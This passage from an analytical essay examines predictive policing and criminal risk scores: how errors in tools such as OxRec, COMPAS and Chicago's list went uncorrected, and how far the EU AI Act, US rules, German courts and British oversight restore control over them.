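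Supporters of scoring can reply that police have always acted on hunches, which nobody can inspect. Chicago's inspector general seems to have had a similar worry. When the city scrapped its models in 2019, the inspector general advised the police to check whether officers' other ways of identifying people at risk had any basis in evidence. The warning visits continued, with officers choosing people in other ways, and anyone visited could still face harsher charges if arrested again. In 2020, someone in McDaniel's position would no longer have had a score to dispute, but would still have had to deal with an officer's reasons for picking him.

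The Pasco case also supports the reply. The formula produced a pool of about 1,800 people, by the sheriff's count in a petition published by the Southern Poverty Law Center. Analysts then chose about 100 of them by hand. They also helped to pick a "Top 5" of supposed key figures in criminal networks, and the manual gave no criteria for this list. Wojtecki was on it. The sheriff's office said that he belonged to a gang, which he and his mother denied, and would not explain further. He could hardly contest intelligence that nobody would describe, whereas he could have challenged a published points total by showing that he had only one arrest.

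The reply works best for a tool like the PSA, because Lewis's lawyer can check the entries and recalculate the score. It does not work for New York's COMPAS, because the answer to question 19 was an evaluator's opinion and the secret formula hid its effect on the score. A written opinion from the evaluator would have been better for Rodríguez, because the board could have compared it directly with his clean record.

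A published scale also has less of an advantage in openness over people who must explain their decisions. A lawyer can cross-examine an officer about why she searched a car, and an appeal court can read a judge's reasons for a sentence. The officer or judge may not give the true reason, as Olson's stop shows. But an official who has to give reasons can still be more open than a score that the person being scored never hears about, however simple its formula.

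### Records that would show how often errors are corrected

Nobody has good figures on how often people find errors in their scores or get them corrected. Spitler, in *Fighting Pre-Crime?*, says it is largely unknown whether police forces have re-examined the data behind their tools. Chicago's inspector general found records that showed people committing crimes after their recorded deaths, or having more gun incidents over four years than over ten. These errors affected a small percentage of the 399,412 people with scores, but even 1 per cent would be almost 4,000 people.

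Avon and Somerset has published more than most forces, and its figures show why totals are not enough. In 2025 its reoffending model had a precision of 0.755, so about one in four people it flagged did not reoffend. It flagged 34 per cent of those who reoffended. Together with the model's reported accuracy of 99.2 per cent, these figures imply that out of 100,000 people, it would flag about 440, including about 110 who would not reoffend, and miss about 640 who would.

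The force also reported a Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure that combines all four kinds of right and wrong prediction, of 0.71. The other three figures imply a value of about 0.50, so either one of the four is wrong or they come from different tests. The number of people in each group would show which, but when someone requested data on true and false positives, the force answered that this was "not recorded information".

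Liberty, a British human rights group that supports Pegram's legal challenge, wants police to tell anyone affected by an AI-assisted decision and give them enough information to challenge it. It also wants a traceable record of how each decision was made and a named person responsible for it. Police could reasonably object to telling suspects during an investigation, or to sending a letter about a child's exploitation score to a home where the exploiter may live. They could then delay the notice or send it to an independent reviewer. Neither objection would justify permanently keeping a score secret from someone like Pegram.

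For each challenge, an agency would need to record when the person learned of the score, which entry they disputed, whether staff changed the entry, and how long that took. It should also record the score before and after the challenge, and whether anyone reconsidered decisions based on the old score. Rodríguez's record would have shown that an official agreed with him in September but that he had no new score by January.

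Such a log would count only the errors that people noticed, so the agency would also have to look for errors itself. Each year it could pick 1,000 scored people at random, check their entries against court and police files, and recalculate their scores. Suppose the audit found that 80 of them had been put in the wrong risk band and, according to the log, the agency had already corrected only four of those 80 scores. The agency would know it was fixing about one serious error in 20. Without the audit, it could cite the small number of corrections in the log as proof that mistakes were rare.

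## Has outside oversight restored control?

An agency that audits its own scores has little reason to look for embarrassing errors, so outside oversight is important. Legislators have banned some tools and set requirements for the use of others, courts have struck down police powers, and inspectors have examined the software. How much control these measures restore depends largely on what outsiders are allowed to examine and whether anyone must act on their findings.

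### What the European ban forbids

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has banned the sale or use of AI systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone from personal data. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, stresses that the ban applies only if a system meets all of the article's conditions.

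The word "solely" leaves many predictions outside the ban. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*, published two days after the ban took effect, a prediction may be lawful if it is also based on something besides profiling and personality. These other elements must be real, substantial and meaningful, so that police cannot simply add a token factor. The guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page on the ban by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, so courts will have to decide what is enough.

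Pasco County's list shows how hard it could be to judge whether people played a substantial part in a decision. Analysts cut the list by hand from about 1,800 names to about 100. If a European police force did the same with AI, it could argue that the analysts' choice was a real and substantial element of the decision. A critic could answer that the analysts chose only among people the profile had already flagged.

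The ban also expressly exempts tools that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, as long as that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The guidelines give the example of software that flags dangerous behaviour in a crowd, which a person then meaningfully assesses. The exception suits forecasts less well than investigations, because a detective can point to footage or a fingerprint, but nobody can have evidence of a crime that hasn't happened. The Future of Privacy Forum nevertheless treats assessments of reoffending as covered by the exception, presumably because an earlier conviction is a verifiable fact. On that reading, the exception could cover most of the scores that courts and probation services use.

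The ban does not cover forecasts about places if they do not profile individuals. The Act's stated reason for the ban is that the state should judge people on what they actually do, and a map of burglary risk does not assess individuals. But people who live in an area marked on the map may still meet more police, and a feedback loop can distort a map as easily as a list of names. The Act's list of high-risk police systems concerns assessments of people, so patrol maps may also be exempt from the duties that apply to those systems. Statewatch wants a ban on forecasts about both people and places.

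In the guidelines, the European Commission interprets a neighbouring ban more strictly. Article 5(1)(c) forbids some kinds of social scoring, such as cutting the benefits of residents whom software rates as untrustworthy because they returned library books late. Officials cannot escape that ban just by adding their own assessment, because the Commission says it still applies if the AI score plays "a sufficiently important role" in the final decision. The wording explains the difference, since the ban on social scoring doesn't require the score to be the sole cause of the treatment. If legislators had also left "solely" out of the ban on crime prediction, police would have to show how much a score affected their decisions, not only that a person had contributed to them.

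### Why OxRec escaped the ban

In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the Dutch justice inspectorate classes OxRec, the probation service's risk tool, as high-risk rather than as a system prohibited by Article 5. It finds that OxRec looks prohibited at first sight, because it uses profiling to predict whether people will commit crimes. However, the final rating does not rest solely on profiling, because the probation officer also uses their own judgement of matters such as the person's housing and attitude.

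This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the inspectorate's warning that the officers' involvement might not be meaningful, partly because their training compared their unaided judgement to a coin toss. Under the Commission's test, involvement that was not meaningful could not keep OxRec out of the ban. The inspectorate did not say this. It had found only a risk that officers deferred to the score, and it lacked the evidence to confirm or rule out that they did. OxRec's legality therefore depends on how officers reached their ratings, which nobody has established.

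The answer also depends on which prediction a lawyer examines. The inspectorate looked at the officer's final rating. The court also saw OxRec's own percentage, and for that number the officer only entered 13 facts. The service could reply that some of those facts, such as past convictions, are objective and verifiable. But the arrests on almost any police list are too, so the ban would forbid very little if such facts were enough to exempt a tool.

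Three older tools that Dutch officers use for men accused or convicted of sexual offences fall outside the Act. The inspectorate reasons that people devised their scoring rules, so the tools do not infer anything and are not AI systems. This reasoning is hard to defend, because the tools' developers also used data on past offenders. The probation service had similarly argued that OxRec was not AI because it doesn't keep learning, but the inspectorate answered that the Act does not require continuous learning. A European version of the PSA, with its nine facts and whole-number points, would probably start the same dispute.

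### Duties that begin in 2027 or 2030

Use of a banned tool must stop immediately, but the duties for high-risk tools have not yet begun. These duties include managing risks, checking data, keeping logs and designing the system for human oversight under Article 14. They were due to start in August 2026, but that July the European Union amended the Act and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for tools like OxRec, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

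The deadline for tools that public authorities already use is 2 August 2030, unless a tool's design changes significantly after the duties begin in December 2027. This gives agencies an incentive to leave poor tools alone, because an agency that redesigned one in 2028 would have to meet the duties at once rather than by 2030.

Laws older than the AI Act already applied to OxRec, so Dutch officials did not need to wait for the Act. Data protection law required an impact assessment for this kind of profiling, but the probation organisations had never carried one out for OxRec. The tool's inputs also included the person's income and a score for their neighbourhood, which the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards as likely stand-ins for race or nationality. Equality law allows an agency to use such facts only under strict conditions. For example, the agency must show that they make the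 tool substantially better and that it has no reasonable alternative.

The probation service had defended the neighbourhood score by saying that it changed the predicted risk by only 0 to 2 per cent on average. This weakened the legal case for using the score, because a fact that barely affects the prediction can hardly be necessary to it. The inspectorate concluded that using OxRec with these two facts was unlawful. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid was more cautious and told parliament that the service would investigate whether the two facts led to discrimination.

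### Seven years unnoticed, then a pause

OxRec's software faults dated from 2018, but the service's boards did not hear of them until the inspectorate's warning in July 2025. On a pessimistic reading, oversight failed for seven years despite repeated scrutiny. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, and a member of parliament raised the issue. The minister replied that the score reflected people's social and economic status, but did not explain why it could not also act as a stand-in for ethnicity. In 2021 university researchers and an official advisory council each published a study of risk assessment. None of this uncovered the faults, because a parliamentary question or a policy review cannot reveal a wrong number in a computer program.

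On a more hopeful reading, the faults were discovered soon after it became someone's job to read the code. The inspectorate began its first investigation of algorithms in January 2025, and within about six months it had found enough to warn the boards. The service paused the tool seven months later.

It is less clear how much power the inspectorate had. The Future of Privacy Forum writes that the justice ministry instructed the service to adjust OxRec or stop using it, but the ministry's letter describes the pause as the service's decision. The inspectorate had called a pause logical if the service could not fix the faults quickly. It also passed on the service's warning that stopping would badly disrupt its work, and admitted that it had not studied the likely effects. The inspection succeeded with an agency that was willing to stop, so it does not show what would have happened if the boards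 had refused.

The hopeful reading explains more of what happened, since every review had missed the faults until the inspectors checked the program. But the organisation regained much more control than the people it scored. At the usual rate, officers would have completed roughly 25,000 more OxRec assessments between the warning and the pause. In its letter, the ministry announces no plan to tell people that their scores were wrong or to reopen their cases. The service still uses the three tools for sexual offences, although the inspectorate found no evidence that anyone had tested two of them on Dutch offenders.

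### Los Angeles, Chicago and Santa Cruz

American inspectors general have had mixed results. From 2011, Los Angeles police ran a programme called LASER, in which they gave people points for such things as gang membership, gun arrests and being on parole. They used the totals to list "chronic offenders" for officers to watch. After residents protested, the civilian board that oversees the department asked its inspector general to investigate. The inspector general's review, published in March 2019, found that officers had chosen people inconsistently and that 44 per cent of those labelled chronic offenders had at most one arrest for a violent crime. The police had suspended the list in August 2018, while under scrutiny, and they ended LASER a month after the review.

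The review helped to end a programme whose staff had not applied its criteria consistently, but it had less effect on PredPol, which the department also used. The inspector general could not tell whether PredPol reduced crime, partly because the records of how long officers spent in the marked squares were unreliable. The police apparently did not consider this reason enough to stop using the software. They kept it for another year and dropped it in April 2020, citing the pandemic's effect on their budget.

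In Chicago, the inspector general deserves even less credit for ending the programme. The police kept scoring people for three years after RAND's discouraging evaluation, then switched off the models in November 2019, before the inspector general's advisory appeared in January 2020. The police already knew about the inquiry, so it may have hastened their decision. The advisory made the scores' errors public, but the warning visits continued.

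In June 2020, Santa Cruz, California, one of the first cities to use PredPol, became the first in the United States to ban predictive policing. Its ban applies to forecasts about people and places, including the maps that the European ban does not cover. The council can permit such software only if peer-reviewed research shows that it will not perpetuate bias. The city's police chief had already stopped using PredPol in 2017, so the ban did not change what officers were doing. It matters more for the future, because a chief who wants to bring forecasts back must persuade elected councillors in public. Residents of Chicago and Pasco County never had that say over the lists used there.

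### American rules that require a human

In 2025 Virginia passed a law on the use of AI in criminal cases. It requires the responsible human official to make every decision about matters such as bail, sentencing, probation and parole. Defendants may challenge an AI tool's recommendation in any way the law already allows.

The law would stop a court from handing sentencing over to software, but it changes little about how courts use risk scores now. Virginia's judges already made the decisions themselves, and the state's tool still influenced their sentences. The law does not require that judges have enough time or information to disagree with a score. It also gives defendants no new right to see how a tool works, so someone scored by a secret formula has the same problem Eric Loomis had in Wisconsin. It may not cover a points sheet that staff add up by hand, because it is written for tools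 based on AI.

Federal rules require more, but only of federal agencies. In April 2025 the White House budget office told them to treat AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights. Agencies must test such systems before using them, monitor them and give people a way to appeal, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. "A principal basis" is a broader test than "solely" because it also covers decisions that a person considers but that rest mainly on a score.

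These rules do not bind state courts or local police, who make most of the decisions in American criminal justice. They also might not cover a flag that one agency passes to another. If Border Patrol software prompted a stop like Kyle Olson's, both agencies could still cite the licence plate as the basis.

Congress set stricter requirements for one tool, the risk score for federal prisoners now called PATTERN. The First Step Act of 2018 required the Justice Department to create the score, review it every year and publish the results. The score affects which prisoners can use credits towards early release. By the end of 2021, researchers working on the reviews had found scoring errors, and the department had issued a corrected version. The researchers also found that the tool overestimated the risk of general reoffending for many Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners. The reviews did not fix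 the overestimates, but the scoring errors came to light after about two years, compared with seven for OxRec, and the reviews did not depend on a journalist or inspector taking an interest.

### Germany's ruling on police data

Courts can restrict a tool before it has produced a score. In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police run software across their databases to find links between people. Police in Hesse were already using a system built on software from the American company Palantir. The court held that analysing stored data intrudes on people's privacy beyond the intrusion of collecting it, because it can reveal things that no single record contains. Police therefore need a stronger justification for more intrusive analysis. For the most intrusive kinds, they must have identified a sufficiently specific danger to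 something as important as a person's life or liberty.

This reflects Zedner's objection to pre-crime more closely than the AI Act does. Police must identify a danger before they run the most intrusive analysis, and they cannot use the analysis itself to find a reason to suspect someone.

The court struck down Hamburg's law but gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own, and let the police keep using the system with restrictions until then. Hesse amended its law and kept the software. The court changed the conditions under which police may search the data, but did not test whether the results were accurate. Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia also use Palantir's software, but each German state has its own police law, so someone may have to challenge each law separately.

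### Britain's many tools and weak checks

Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism* (2025) found that at least 33 British police forces had used predictive tools. Of these, 32 had forecast crime in particular places and 11 had made predictions about people. Amnesty called for a ban on both. Copying the EU's ban in Britain instead would not affect the 22 forces that had forecast only places.

Parliament has instead relaxed the restrictions on significant decisions that police software makes alone. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, police may automate these decisions unless they rely on sensitive data, such as someone's health or ethnicity. Police must normally tell the person affected, let them contest the decision and provide a human review. They can withhold these safeguards to protect an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision. None of the PSA's nine facts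 is sensitive in this sense, so a similar British tool could in principle make decisions by itself.

The Act is clearer than the EU's ban about which decisions count as fully automated. A decision counts if no human was meaningfully involved, so adding a clerk who approves everything does not change its legal status. But the Act also ended a requirement for police to log why they looked up someone's data, a record that would have helped an outside reviewer.

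Voluntary commitments have not restored control. Cardoso (2026), in *Police use of AI*, an article for the human rights group Liberty, says that every police chief in England and Wales signed a covenant in 2023 promising to use AI transparently and responsibly, and that the public is still waiting for them to keep the promise. In Bristol, the database behind the police and council's risk models held information on more than 90 per cent of residents. A police ethics committee had warned in 2016 that the public must know why and how the force was making such predictions, but nobody told residents. The force said it had a dedicated group to review the ethics of its AI, but in 2023 it disclosed that the group had not met. It said this was because none of its models had raised potential ethical issues, a conclusion it must have reached without the group.

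In 2026 the government created Police.AI, a body meant to have the expertise to examine police systems. A research project called Probable Futures has mapped more than 70 AI tools in use in England and Wales. Mark Rowley, who heads London's Metropolitan Police, argued in June 2026 that forces should not have to wait for legislation whenever they want to use a new technology. Cardoso agrees that waiting each time would be impractical and proposes one general law for all such tools, and a regulator with real power over the police. She also wants ministers to fund a new tool only if the force can show that it is effective, safe and compatible with people's rights.

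Her argument for a general law is strong, because rules about risk scores would miss much of what can go wrong. In 2025, for example, West Midlands Police relied on false information from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot when fans of an Israeli football club were banned from a match in Birmingham. Copilot had not scored anyone, but its mistake influenced how the police treated a group of people.

### Finding out whether oversight changes decisions

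The OxRec pause created an unplanned experiment. For assessments made after the pause began, when officers no longer saw the score, researchers could work out which band OxRec would have given and compare it with the officer's rating. When officers could see OxRec's band, their ratings matched it in 78 per cent of cases. If they still match in 75 per cent, officers were mostly reaching the same ratings anyway, so the score had taken little control from them and the pause restored little. If the figure has dropped to 55 per cent, the score had probably been shaping more than a fifth of all ratings.

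The researchers would have to use the officer's first rating, because a colleague may now review it before the report goes to court. They could then check whether the advice to courts also changed, and whether judges' decisions changed with it.

Police.AI could measure the effect of its inspections by inspecting a randomly chosen half of the 70 tools in its first year and the rest in its second. Suppose that by the end of the first year, police forces have corrected or withdrawn 14 of the 35 inspected tools and 4 of the 35 not yet inspected. About 10 of the 14 changes would then be due to the inspections, and the other 4 would probably have happened anyway.

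Inspectors would also need to check what happens to the people affected, because a force can withdraw a tool without changing its decisions. For example, a force might visit 100 people because of their scores, then stop using the scores after an inspection. If officers are still visiting 90 of those people six months later, the inspection has done little for those 90 unless they can now find out why the police chose them and challenge the reason.
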